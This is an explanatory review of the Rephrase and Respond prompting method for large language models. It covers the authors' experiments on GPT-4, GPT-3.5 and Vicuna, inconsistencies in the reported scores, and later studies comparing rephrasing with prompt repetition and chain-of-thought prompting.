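# Rephrase and Respond: Quanquan Gu and colleagues on letting language models clarify the questions they are asked

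## The method and the misreading it was built to fix

Rephrase and Respond (RaR) is a prompting method for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model restates a question in its own words and adds detail to it before answering. Yihe Deng, Weitong Zhang, Zixiang Chen and Quanquan Gu of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed the method in *Rephrase and Respond* on November 7, 2023, and revised the paper on April 18, 2024. They argue that models often misread questions that look clear to the people who wrote them, and that a model can avoid many of the resulting errors by first stating what it takes the question to mean.

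### Prompts, examples and written reasoning

A language model continues the text it receives one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it, including the tokens the model has just produced. In *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) define a prompt as an input that guides the output of a generative model. It can be a question, an instruction, or a document with an instruction attached. Since the wording of a prompt affects the quality of the answer, researchers have developed many general methods for writing one. Schulhoff and colleagues catalog 58 of them, including RaR. Like many of them, RaR is a template, a fixed piece of text with a slot for the user's question.

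RaR in its basic form is zero-shot, meaning that the user states the task without giving any solved examples. In few-shot prompting, the user includes a few. To get English words translated into Spanish, for example, a user could write an instruction to translate them (zero-shot), or write "Night: Noche" and then "Morning:", leaving the model to infer the task from the pattern (few-shot). According to *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024), even a few good examples improve performance on complex tasks, but they make the prompt longer, and the choice of examples can sway the model in unintended ways.

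Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a model to write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. Once written, the steps become part of the text from which the model generates that answer. Zero-shot CoT adds a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" to the question, while few-shot CoT supplies examples with worked solutions. Deng and colleagues illustrate both with the question of whether Barack Obama was born in an even year. In the zero-shot case, the model states his birth date, identifies the year as 1961, divides it by two and answers no. In the few-shot case, the prompt first works through the same question for Donald Trump (1946, yes) and Marie Curie (1867, no), and the model follows the pattern. When RaR appeared, CoT was the familiar way to correct a model's mistakes on reasoning questions, and the paper compares the two methods throughout.

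### Was Mother Teresa born in an even month?

The paper's motivating example comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), who studied in *Physics of Language Models* whether models can use memorized facts, not just recite them. In one test, they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether various people were born in an even month, and told it to answer yes or no concisely. GPT-4 struggled, although it could state the birth dates. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a model has trouble performing even a single operation on a stored fact unless it writes the fact down first.

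Deng and colleagues took up the same kind of question and came to a different view. Asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, GPT-4 could reply that August, the eighth month, is odd. It would correct itself when asked whether it knew what "even" means. But its explanations suggested that it had understood the question in an unexpected way. Sometimes it took an "even month" to be one with an even number of days. It could also class February as odd because its length is irregular. Its output varied between attempts, so there was no single misreading that a user could learn to avoid.

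August has 31 days, so GPT-4 is correct to call it odd if the question is about the number of days, but nobody meant to ask that. The day count and the month's number give the same answer from January to July, except for February in leap years, and opposite answers from August to December. Someone who tried the question only on people with spring birthdays would therefore not notice the misreading.

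The phrase "even day" caused similar trouble. When asked whether Obama was born on an even day, GPT-4 answered no and described August 4 as "an even date but an odd day." People take the phrase to mean the day of the month, but Deng and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret it as the day of the week or of the year.

Gu and colleagues explain these cases with the idea of a frame, which comes from social science. A frame is the scheme through which a person interprets a message, and two people with different experiences can draw different conclusions from the same words. People apply their frames out of habit and change them only when something doesn't fit. The researchers hypothesize that language models have frames too, and that these often differ from human ones.

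If that is right, people will have trouble spotting the problem. The usual advice, including OpenAI's own, is to write specific and detailed prompts, but a person who sees only one meaning in "even month" has no reason to specify it. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Deng and colleagues ask whether people know if a question is clear enough for a language model, and answer "Not really."

The paper uses "frame" as a name for a pattern in GPT-4's answers and does not identify anything inside the model that corresponds to it. Its evidence for particular misreadings comes largely from explanations that GPT-4 wrote, which may not accurately describe how the model reached its answers. The example also does not rule out Allen-Zhu and Li's diagnosis, because a model that explains itself will usually write down the month as well.

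Deng and colleagues also recommend that both people and models review benchmark questions for clarity. Benchmarks are the standard sets of questions with which researchers test models, and if a question has a second reading that its writers overlooked, a wrong answer reveals little about the ability under test. In one benchmark puzzle, people flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must say whether the coin is still heads up. The puzzle's writers meant "flip" as "turn over," but GPT-4 might take it as a random toss, which is what flipping a coin usually means in English.

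### One prompt or two

The remedy borrows a habit from conversation, where people often repeat a question back in their own words before answering it. In One-step RaR, the user puts the question in quotation marks and adds a single line:

"Rephrase and expand the question, and respond."

The model rephrases the question and answers it in one reply. When asked whether Obama was born on an even day, GPT-4 first rephrased the question to ask whether the former president's birthday fell on an even-numbered day of the month. It then gave the date, August 4, 1961, and answered yes. The rephrasing replaced the vague "even day" with a definite phrase, and GPT-4 generated its answer from text that included that phrase.

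Two-step RaR uses two prompts. The first gives a rephrasing model the question and an instruction to rewrite and expand it to help the model answer better, while keeping all the original information. For example, GPT-4 rephrased a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth month to ask whether he was born in an even-numbered month, counting January as 1 and December as 12. The second prompt gives a responding model both wordings, labeled as original and rephrased, and an instruction to use the answer to the rephrased question to answer the original.

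The same model can rephrase a question and answer it, or a stronger model can rephrase questions for a weaker one. Researchers can also keep the rewritten questions and reuse them, for instance to clean up a benchmark.

Two-step RaR includes the original question in the second prompt because a rewrite can change what the user asked. For example, one puzzle stated that yesterday was April 30 and asked for tomorrow's date. Vicuna, a much weaker open model, rewrote it to say that *today* was April 30, which changes the correct answer from May 2 to May 1. The responding model could catch this error only if it also saw the original question. It may still miss the error, since the prompt tells it to work from the rewritten question. One-step RaR doesn't need to add the original question because its only prompt already contains it.

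The first version of the paper contains an example of this danger. It illustrates both procedures with the question of whether Obama was born on an even day, but the rewritten question is whether his birth *year* is an even number. The answer given is no, which is correct for the year, 1961, but wrong for the day, August 4. The change is probably a drafting slip rather than a model's output, but it is easy to miss because the rewritten question reads so naturally.

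### The procedures in symbols

The first version of the paper also writes RaR and CoT in the same notation. Let *x* be the question, *z* the added instruction and *y* the answer. A language model defines a probability distribution *p* over the texts it might generate from a given input, and ~ means that the model samples a text from *p*. The rewritten question is *x′*, and the steps of a chain of thought are *s*₁ to *s*ₘ.

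| Method | What the model generates, and from what |
|---|---|
| One-step RaR | [*x′*, *y*] ~ *p*( · given *x*, *z*) |
| Two-step RaR | *x′* ~ *p*₁( · given *x*, *z*), then *y* ~ *p*₂( · given *x*, *x′*) |
| Chain-of-thought | [*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ, *y*] ~ *p*( · given *x*, *z*) |

In One-step RaR, a single model writes the rephrased question and the answer in one pass. In Two-step RaR, *p*₁ is the model that rephrases the question and *p*₂ is the model that responds, with the rephrased question as part of its input. For few-shot CoT, *z* stands for the worked examples and comes before the question instead of after it.

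Written this way, One-step RaR and CoT have the same form. In both, the model writes something before the answer, and the answer depends on it. In RaR that text is a clearer question, and in CoT it is a series of steps toward a solution. Deng and colleagues treat this as a difference in kind. They also consider that RaR takes less computation, on the grounds that it generates one improved question while CoT generates numerous intermediate steps. In practice the distinction is less clear than this notation makes it look, because a model may work out part of the answer while expanding the question.

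RaR can also be combined with chain-of-thought prompting. In the zero-shot case, a user adds "let's think step by step" to the RaR prompt. In the few-shot case, the model first rewrites the worked examples, and the improved versions replace the originals in the prompt. This keeps the prompt short but removes the safeguard that Two-step RaR provides for questions, which is to keep the original alongside the rephrased version.

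### Prompt search, self-correction and the claimed advantages

Researchers had models improve prompts before RaR. Automatic Prompt Engineer, covered in *The Prompt Canvas* (2024), searches a set of prompts for one that leads to high-quality output. Systems of this type typically generate many candidates, score them and refine the best ones over several rounds. The score may be the accuracy of the resulting answers, which requires questions with known answers, or a statistical measure of how much the output depends on the input. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers generally use it to polish one template for a whole task rather than repeat the search for every question a user types. RaR rewrites each question individually and without scoring, so nothing in the procedure checks whether the rewrite is better than the original.

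Self-correction methods revise the model's answer, whereas in RaR the model rephrases the question before answering it. In Self-Refine, another technique in *The Prompt Canvas*, a model produces a result, generates feedback on it and revises it until some stopping condition is met. Deng and colleagues cite research suggesting that models may be unable to correct their own reasoning in this way. Another plausible reason to intervene earlier is that a model that has taken "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days can check its answer about August repeatedly and find no mistake.

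Gu and colleagues claim three main advantages for their method. It treats the model as a black box, so it works with commercial systems that users can reach only through an online service. It requires no training and no questions with known answers, which makes it cheap and, in their view, applicable to any question. It can also be combined with CoT and other prompting techniques.

A restated question also gives the person who asked it some indication of how the model interpreted it. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrote the question about Lincoln's birth month to be about whether he was born in "a month with an even number of days." A yes or no alone would have hidden this misreading, but users can spot it if the system displays the rewrite and they read it.

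## The authors' experiments on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna

Deng and colleagues tested RaR on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B in the fall of 2023, querying GPT-4 between October 1 and October 30. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the scores below do not show how much RaR would help a current model.

### Ten tasks and 1,888 questions

Four of the ten tasks concern birth dates. Three ask whether a famous person was born on an even day, in an even month or in an even year (105 questions each), and the fourth asks whether one person was born earlier than another (104 questions). Allen-Zhu and Li devised these tasks but had not released their data, so Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 generate a list of 105 famous people and their birth dates. The answer key therefore contains dates that GPT-4 could already state. This suits a test of whether a model can use facts it can recall, but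 nobody would notice if a date were wrong.

The other six tasks test common sense and the handling of symbols:

- Commonsense questions (220) come with five possible answers. One asks what creativity is the best way to do, with options such as "sew" and "express yourself."
- Date understanding (369) requires the model to work out a date from a short description, such as the day after the last day of 1899. The researchers left out the multiple-choice options to make the task harder.
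- Sports (220) asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. "Juan Soto shot from beyond the arc" is not, because Soto plays baseball and the phrase comes from basketball.
- Last letters asks the model to join the last letters of two names or of four (220 questions for each version). For "Beth Joel" the answer is "hl."
- Coin flip (220) is the puzzle about a coin that people turn over or leave alone. The researchers added the sentence "Flip means reverse" to every question.

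A script marked an answer correct if it contained the exact right word and no wrong one. Deng and colleagues then reread the answers it had marked wrong, according to the notes to their code. This check could only raise scores, so a reply that contained the right word by accident would still have counted as correct. The same script scored answers to the original questions, so the procedure does not obviously favor RaR. But exact matching is less reliable on RaR's longer replies, so the corrections may have affected them more.

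### GPT-4 with and without RaR

In the revised paper, one-step RaR raised GPT-4's average over the ten tasks from 64.95% to 89.77%. The table lists seven of the tasks, ordered by gain.

| Task | Questions | Original question | One-step RaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters, four names | 220 | 21.36% | 86.82% |
| Last letters, two names | 220 | 52.05% | 99.09% |
| Even day | 105 | 54.29% | 93.33% |
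| Coin flip | 220 | 74.55% | 99.09% |
| Date understanding | 369 | 69.92% | 75.88% |
| Sports | 220 | 79.55% | 84.54% |
| Commonsense questions | 220 | 84.09% | 85.45% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 1,888 | 64.95% | 89.77% |

The gains are very uneven. On the even-day task, GPT-4 went from 57 to 98 correct answers out of 105, while on commonsense questions it went from 185 to 188 out of 220. The average weights every task equally. The two last-letter tasks account for about 45% of the total gain, and date understanding, sports and commonsense questions together account for about 5%. A different choice of tasks could easily have produced a much smaller average improvement.

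Chance also affects scores on so few questions. If the 105 people are a random sample of famous people, the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 105), or about 9.6 percentage points. For 220 questions it is about 6.6 points. The 39-point gain on even days is far too large to be due to chance, but the 1.4-point gain on commonsense questions could easily be.

The gains of five or six points on sports and date understanding are harder to judge. GPT-4 answered the same questions with and without RaR, so the appropriate test would count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which can't be worked out from accuracy figures alone.

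Guessing would earn about 50% on a yes-or-no task. Given the margin of error, GPT-4's original scores on even days (54.29%), even months (58.10%) and even years (57.14%) are all consistent with guessing. On the age comparison, GPT-4 already scored 98.44%, so RaR could improve that score very little.

Deng and colleagues treat a large gain as a sign that the original question was poorly designed. By that measure, last letters is the worst-designed task, although its instruction has no obvious second meaning. Coin flip also fits this interpretation poorly, because the question already included the human-written clarification when GPT-4 scored 74.55%. RaR's further gain therefore came after the writers had dealt with the known ambiguity.

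The exact wording of the RaR prompt seems to matter little. In the revised paper, four alternative wordings have averages between 87.17% and 88.97%, slightly below the standard prompt's 89.77% and far above the 64.95% for the original questions.

The researchers also had GPT-4 rephrase its own rephrasings over three rounds, starting from the question of whether Abraham Lincoln was born on an even day. In one run, GPT-4 specified the day of the month in the first round. In another, its first rewrite still said "an even day" and asked for more details about his birth date, and it didn't mention the day of the month until the third. The questions grew longer with each round. Deng and colleagues conclude that repeated rephrasing may clarify a concept that the first attempt missed. Their caution is appropriate, since the evidence is two runs on one question.

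### Rewrites by weaker models

To compare models, the researchers used Two-step RaR and had each model answer the questions it had rewritten. GPT-4 improved the most. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna made smaller gains on most tasks and did slightly worse on some, including commonsense questions and sports. The researchers left Vicuna out of the four-name last-letter task because its score there was close to zero.

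Many of the weaker models' rewrites were not much use. Vicuna often returned something close to the original, such as a request for Obama's birthday "and is it an even day?", which left the unclear phrase unchanged. Other rewrites changed the meaning, as when Vicuna turned "yesterday" into "today" in the date puzzle. GPT-3.5 was better at expanding questions but sometimes added conditions that weren't in the original. Asked whether it was plausible that the football player Amari Cooper scored a touchdown, it rewrote the question to be about "a recent game or event."

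Such changes may not show up in accuracy scores. GPT-3.5 took the question about Lincoln's birth month to be about the number of days in that month. Lincoln was born in February 1809, which had 28 days, so the answer is yes on either reading, and the model's answer could count as correct even though it had misread the question.

GPT-4 also appears to have answered the wrong question in at least one case. A sports question in the paper's appendix asks whether it is plausible that Sean Couturier, a hockey player, passed the puck in the Stanley Cup. GPT-4's reply instead discusses whether Couturier could have "maradona'd the defender," decides that he might have performed a hockey version of a move by the soccer player Diego Maradona, and answers yes. The researchers marked this correct, since the answer to the original question is also yes. The appendix may, however, have paired the reply with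 the wrong question.

GPT-3.5 also ended its rewrite with a request to rephrase and add details in 45 of the 220 sports questions and 21 of the 369 date questions. When given these rewritten questions, it rephrased them again instead of answering. The researchers therefore deleted every sentence containing the word "rephrase" from GPT-3.5's rewrites on these two tasks. This was reasonable for an experiment, but GPT-3.5's scores on these tasks reflect some human cleaning as well as the method.

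Deng and colleagues then gave Vicuna the questions that GPT-4 had rewritten. The first version of the paper contains these results, converted here into numbers of correct answers:

| Task | With Vicuna's own rewrites | With GPT-4's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 128 of 220 (58.18%) | 131 of 220 (59.55%) |
| Sports | 112 of 220 (50.91%) | 134 of 220 (60.91%) |
| Date understanding | 123 of 369 (33.33%) | 145 of 369 (39.30%) |
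| Last letters, two names | 12 of 220 (5.45%) | 24 of 220 (10.91%) |

The researchers describe the improvement as remarkable on several tasks. The best case is sports, where Vicuna gave 22 more correct answers, although it started from about the level of guessing. On commonsense questions the difference is three answers. For one of the birth-date tasks, the revised paper's two scores are 58.10% and 61.90%, or 61 and 65 correct answers out of 105, a difference well within the margin of error.

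A stronger model's rewrites therefore seem to help a weaker one a little, but they do not bring it close to the stronger model's performance. On the last-letters task, Vicuna doubled its score but still failed nine times out of ten, while GPT-4 was almost perfect with RaR.

### The comparisons with chain-of-thought

The main ten-task table compares RaR only with the original question, not with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, so it doesn't show whether "Let's think step by step" would have produced the same gains. This is a serious omission because CoT was the obvious alternative. Wei and colleagues (2022), who introduced few-shot CoT, had used several of the same datasets, including last letters and coin flip.

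The paper compares the two methods elsewhere, on a smaller set of problems from two tasks outside the main ten. Deng and colleagues say they are highlighting examples where zero-shot CoT fails to help.

The first consists of 105 Chinese idioms, again generated by GPT-4. Each idiom has four characters, and the model must supply the first from the other three. For example, given 事求是, it must produce 实 to complete 实事求是 ("seek truth from facts"). Allen-Zhu and Li had found this task difficult for GPT models.

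The second is StereoSet, which tests for bias about gender, race, profession and religion. The researchers used 220 of its examples. Each has a sentence of context and three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and one that is unrelated. In the example from the slides by Deng and colleagues, the context is that someone's swim coach is Muslim. The model has to say whether it is more accurate that he fasted in late August, that he likes rap music and pork, or that Druids lived in what is now Ireland.

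The researchers report two scores for StereoSet. The Language Modeling Score measures how often the model chooses a related option over the unrelated one. The Fair Score, which they added, is the share of replies in which the model gives the answer that the context does not determine which of the two related options to choose.

| Measure | Original question | Zero-shot CoT | RaR |
|---|---|---|---|
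| Chinese idioms: accuracy | 32.38% | 31.43% | 35.24% |
| StereoSet: Language Modeling Score | 84.09% | 84.09% | 97.73% |
| StereoSet: Fair Score | 6.82% | 35.00% | 42.27% |

The idiom scores correspond to 34, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 105. Deng and colleagues say that CoT may do worse on such a hard task because the model invents facts in its intermediate steps. That may be true, but one fewer correct answer is no evidence for it, and three more are little evidence that RaR helps.

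StereoSet provides better support. With RaR, GPT-4 almost stopped choosing irrelevant options, while CoT did not change how often it chose them. Both methods greatly increased the Fair Score. RaR's lead over CoT on that score is 16 replies out of 220, which could be due to chance.

The Fair Score is also an odd measure of success in this setup. The authors prompted the model to select the single most sensible answer, so a reply counted as fair only if the model declined to follow that instruction. StereoSet's usual measure of bias is how often a model picks the stereotype over its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. The authors explain this measure but leave it out of the results table.

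Deng and colleagues also use the coin flip task to argue that the quality of a question matters more than reasoning. Without the sentence "Flip means reverse," GPT-4 treated a flip as a random toss, even when told to think step by step. This illustrates well how reasoning can fail to correct a misreading, but it is a single example, and they give no CoT accuracy for the whole task.

For few-shot CoT, the researchers altered worked examples of the last-letter task from Wei and colleagues so that the reasoning used first letters but the final answer was still correct. In one example, the reasoning took E from "Elon" and M from "Musk," joined them to make "EM," and then gave the answer as "nk." GPT-4 tended to copy the faulty procedure and finish with an arbitrary answer. It scored 52.27% on four names when given four such examples, compared with 78.18% when given one.

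RaR raised these scores to 95.45% and 93.64%. On two names, it raised them from 87.21% and 89.04% to 100%. But here GPT-4 rewrote the worked examples, and in the new versions it wrote that the last letter of "Elon" is "n" and the last letter of "Musk" is "k." It had corrected the reasoning as well as rewording the questions, so the comparison is between bad examples and corrected ones.

This is useful because people do write faulty examples. It does not show that RaR improves CoT when the examples are sound. On two names, RaR could not have raised the score, because GPT-4 already scored 100% with the undamaged examples. On four names, even the four damaged examples were better than none, since GPT-4 scored only 21.36% with no examples and no RaR.

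### Differences between the two versions of the paper

Several figures for the main experiment changed between November 2023 and April 2024. The table shows the scores from the first version beside the one-step scores from the revised paper.

| Task | Two-step, first version | One-step, first version | One-step, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters, four names | 86.82% | 68.64% | 86.82% |
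| Last letters, two names | 99.09% | 96.36% | 99.09% |
| Date understanding | 80.45% | 84.54% | 75.88% |
| Sports | 76.42% | 75.88% | 84.54% |
| Even day | 88.18% | 95.00% | 93.33% |

The largest change is on four names, where one-step RaR has 151 correct answers out of 220 in the first version and 191 in the revised one. Both revised last-letter scores equal the two-step scores from the first version. This matters for choosing between one prompt and two, because two-step RaR is well ahead on four names in the first version and the revised figure removes that gap.

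The date and sports scores changed places after the first version, and arithmetic confirms that the first version had them the wrong way round. A score of 75.88% is 280 correct answers out of the 369 date questions, and no whole number out of the 220 sports questions produces it. The other score, 84.54%, fits either task to within about a hundredth of a point, as 186 out of 220 or 312 out of 369. The first version also reversed the two-step scores, since the 80.45% printed for dates is only possible with 220 questions and the 76.42% printed for sports is only possible with 369. In that version, RaR appeared to reduce accuracy on sports from 79.55% to 75.88%, although, according to the text, it improved accuracy on all ten tasks. With the scores corrected, accuracy improves on both tasks.

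The first version's score of 95.00% on even days is impossible with 105 questions, because 99 correct answers would give 94.29% and 100 would give 95.24%. The score does match 209 out of 220, and the other RaR scores for even days, months and years in that version also fit 220 questions but not 105. Either the stated number of questions or the percentages must be wrong. The revised score of 93.33% matches 98 out of 105.

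The revised paper still seems to contain at least one oddity. The original score on the age comparison, 98.44%, does not fit 104 questions, since 102 correct answers would give 98.08% and 103 would give 99.04%. The ten original scores in the first version average 64.95%, the same average as in the revised paper, which suggests that the revised paper still uses this figure.

The first version is also inconsistent about whether one-step or two-step RaR works better. It says in one place that one-step RaR outperforms two-step RaR on six of the ten tasks, and in another that two-step RaR consistently performs better. In its table, one-step RaR is ahead on five tasks, behind on four and level on one.

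None of this is visible in the overall result. One-step RaR averages 89.09% with the first version's figures and 89.77% in the revised paper.

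## Why rephrasing helped, and what later tests found

RaR raised GPT-4's accuracy, but the prompt changes three things at once, and any of them could be the cause. The model gets a clearer question, it writes something before it answers, and the question appears twice in its context.

Deng and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer questions. If they are right, RaR should help a lot on ambiguous questions and hardly at all on others. A clear question written by a person should work just as well, even if the model has to answer immediately. CoT should help less, because the model would still be reasoning from a misreading of the question.

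RaR may instead work as CoT does, by getting the model to write relevant text before it answers. If so, RaR should also help on clear questions, CoT should produce similar gains, and the benefit should disappear whenever the model answers first.

The gains could also come from repetition. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so they process the start of a question without using the end. If the question appears twice, the model can use the entire first copy when it processes the second. If this explains the gains, repeating the question word for word should help as much as rephrasing it.

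More than one of these explanations could be true, and the main cause may differ from task to task.

### GPT-4's replies about even days

The appendix to the revised paper contains GPT-4's replies about whether six famous people were born on an even day. GPT-4 answered each question in its original form, with One-step RaR and with Two-step RaR.

GPT-4 began all six replies to the original question with "No." Four of the six people were born on even days, so four replies are wrong, and GPT-4 gave a different reason in each of those four. It described Obama's birthday as an even date but an odd day. It called Frida Kahlo's birthday, July 6, an odd day. For Stephen Hawking, born on January 8, it wrote that the number is even but that people don't typically use "even day" for dates. For Kanye West, it answered no and then wrote that June 8 "is an even day."

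The reply about Hawking supports the ambiguity explanation, since "even day" is an unusual phrase. But GPT-4 wrote the objection after it had already written "No," so it may have produced a reason to fit the answer. The reply about West is harder to explain as a misreading, because GPT-4 used the phrase as a person would and classified the date correctly, but only after giving the wrong verdict. GPT-4 scored 54.29% on this task, while a model that always answered no would score about 51%, because 186 of the 365 days in a year have odd numbers.

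The table sorts all 18 replies by the wording of the question and by whether GPT-4 gave the date before its verdict.

| Wording | Verdict first | Date first |
|---|---|---|
| Still "even day" | 2 of 6 correct | 1 of 1 correct |
| Clearer rewrite | 1 of 3 correct | 7 of 8 correct |

Stating the date before answering seems to matter more than how the question is reworded. In the one-step reply about Hawking, the rewrite kept the unclear phrase "an even day," but GPT-4 gave the date first and answered correctly. In the two-step reply about Obama, the rewrite clearly asked about the day of the month, but GPT-4 wrongly said no before giving the date as August 4. It also answered "Yes" to a clear rewrite about Leonardo da Vinci, then said that April 15 is an odd-numbered day.

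Kahlo is an exception with both methods. With One-step RaR, GPT-4 correctly said yes before giving her birth date. With Two-step RaR, it concluded that July 6 was not an even day, even though the question was clear and it had given the date first.

Deng and colleagues chose these 18 replies, about six people, as illustrations. The two factors are also hard to separate, because a clearer question may make GPT-4 more likely to start with the date. The two-step prompt adds to the problem by telling the model to use one answer to reach another, which encourages it to work something out first.

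### Rewrites that contain part of the solution

The last-letter tasks contributed more to the average gain than any others, and the replies to them suggest that rephrasing helped by making the model write out its work. Asked for the last letters of "Beth Joel," GPT-4 answered "hel." For "Alexandra Betty" it gave "ara," and for "Paul Liz" it gave "uliz." These answers don't follow any obvious rule, even if "last letters" is taken to mean the last few letters of each word.

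In ten of the twelve RaR replies on two names in the appendix, GPT-4 named the last letter of each word and then joined the letters. All ten are correct. In the other two, it rephrased the question and gave the result without those steps, which was right for "Alexandra Betty" and wrong for "Paul Liz" ("ulz").

The best evidence that ambiguity caused errors is the coin-flip puzzle, where GPT-4 treated a flip as a random toss even when it reasoned step by step. But Deng and colleagues had already defined "flip" when they measured RaR's gain on the task.

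Even with the definition, GPT-4 answered only "No" in both of the appendix's examples where two people flip the coin. In a two-step rewrite of one of these puzzles, it described the first flip as turning the coin "from heads to tails" and asked whether the coin "reverts to its original state" after the second. GPT-4 could then answer "Yes" in one word because the rewrite already contained most of the solution.

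Rewrites of the sports questions add facts in the same way. GPT-4 first rejected the claim that the soccer player Javier Zanetti earned a direct kick. Its one-step rewrite placed the event "during a soccer game," and the model then accepted the claim. The prompt asks the model to "expand" the question, and an athlete's sport is the natural thing to add to a question about that athlete.

The ambiguity explanation has another problem. A model that misunderstands a question should carry the misunderstanding into its rewrite, as GPT-3.5 did with Lincoln's birth month. But GPT-4's rewrites mostly had the meaning people intended, so it must already have been able to find that meaning, and rewriting helped it use it. This is still a kind of clarification, but it is less like correcting a different frame of thought than Deng and colleagues suggest.

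### Memorized facts without ambiguous questions

Allen-Zhu and Li had already produced the same kind of failure in an experiment where misreading was very unlikely. They invented 100,000 people, generated short biographies that included their birth dates, and trained a small language model on the biographies until it could state almost every date. They then trained it on questions and correct answers about whether some of these people were born in an even month, and tested it on other people from the set. The training answers showed that "even" referred to the month's number rather than its number of days.

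One group of models learned to give only the answer. A second group also saw examples that stated the month first, and the researchers tested these models with the month written out.

| People covered by the training questions | Answer only | Month first |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60.4% | 77.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 99.5% |

The task only requires sorting twelve months into two groups, so 10,000 examples should be more than enough. Yet models that had practiced with the month written out scored only 80.3% without it after 10,000 examples, compared with 94.2% when they wrote it. The month they wrote was correct 91.0% of the time. Guessing between the two groups whenever the month was wrong would have given a score of about 95.5%, close to the actual 94.2%, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from recalling the wrong month.

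Allen-Zhu and Li also had models write a row of dots before the answer, and saw no noticeable difference. The model had to write down the fact it needed, not just produce extra tokens.

Their tests of GPT-4 suggest the same thing. They told it to answer concisely whether one person was born earlier than another, a question with no obvious ambiguity. For pairs born between 1900 and 1910, GPT-4 was right 52.3% of the time, while guessing would have been right 54.5%. Yet it could tell whether two numbers up to 12 added up to an even number without writing out the sum. It had trouble when it had to recall a fact and use it in the same step, but not when the numbers it needed were in the prompt.

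This shows that a model can fail on such questions without misreading them. GPT-4 may still have misread "even month," because, unlike the small models, it had not learned the phrase from thousands of labeled examples. Writing the fact down is also not strictly necessary, since the small models reached 95.3% without it after enough training. Allen-Zhu and Li's revised paper reports similar failures by GPT-4 and Llama-3 in May 2024, but does not discuss RaR.

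### Showing the question twice

A later study at Google Research supports the repetition explanation. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models each prompt twice in a row, without rewording it. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The researchers counted a win or a loss when the McNemar test, which compares how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, gave a p-value below 0.1.

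When models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, including some losses, so the effect is clearly real. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In one test, the model had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, with the request at the end. Repetition raised the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33% to 97.33%, presumably because the model had already processed the request when it reached the second copy of the list. The researchers designed this task and one other to demonstrate the method. They also ran three multiple-choice benchmarks with the answer options before the question, an order that favors repetition. These setups account for 35 of the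 70 comparisons, so at least 12 of the wins came from ordinary setups.

Repetition probably explains little of RaR's gain on the even-day questions. These are short and the important phrase comes at the end, so the model has already processed everything when it starts to answer. Repetition is more likely to have helped on the coin flip task, where "flip means reverse" comes after the story, so GPT-4 processed each "flips" before it reached the definition. If the question were repeated, the definition in the first copy would come before the story in the second. Deng and colleagues could easily have checked this by repeating the question unchanged, but they did not run that test.

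Earlier results on repetition were mixed. According to Leviathan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that asking a model to re-read a question improves its reasoning, while Shaier (2024) found no gain from repeating only the question part of a prompt.

When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the benefit of repetition almost vanished, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They had expected this, because such reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt. They also observe that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to repeat the user's request. Such models may already do part of RaR without being prompted.

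### RaR against chain-of-thought on later models

In *SQuARE*, Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues at Intel Labs (2025) made the direct comparison missing from RaR's main experiment. They tested both methods on three sets of factual questions. TriviaQA contains trivia, HotpotQA requires combining facts from several documents, and ASQA consists of questions with more than one valid reading. They gave the models relevant passages and two worked examples. In the RaR examples, the answer follows the rewritten question with no reasoning in between, so the test isolates rephrasing fairly well.

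SQuARE is their own method, in which the model writes and answers three related questions before it answers the original one.

| Dataset and model | Passages only | CoT | RaR | SQuARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, GPT-4o | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 45.3 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 33.5 |
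| ASQA, GPT-4o | 30.4 | 31.9 | 30.1 | 31.7 |
| ASQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 28.8 |

RaR and CoT scored about the same. The paper gives 200 questions per dataset, but GPT-4o's scores on TriviaQA and HotpotQA fit 150 questions rather than 200, since 92.7% of 200 would be 185.4 correct answers. If there were 150, RaR beat CoT by three answers on TriviaQA and one on HotpotQA. With Llama 3.1 8B, RaR lost by two answers out of 200 on TriviaQA and five out of 200 on HotpotQA.

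If RaR worked mainly by removing ambiguity, it should do best on ASQA. There it scored slightly higher than CoT with Llama but lower with GPT-4o, where it did no better than the passages alone. ASQA is a flawed test of this idea, however, because it rewards answers that cover several readings of a question, and a rephrased question may keep only one. SQuARE beat RaR in five of the six rows, which fits the view that writing more relevant material helps, although most of these differences are also small.

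Fleischer and colleagues also tested the methods without worked examples. GPT-4o scored 87.3 on TriviaQA with RaR and 1.3 with CoT, probably because of the script that extracted the final answers, which the researchers say worked less often without examples. GPT-4o scored 88.7 with no passages and no special prompt, so a lack of knowledge can hardly explain the 1.3.

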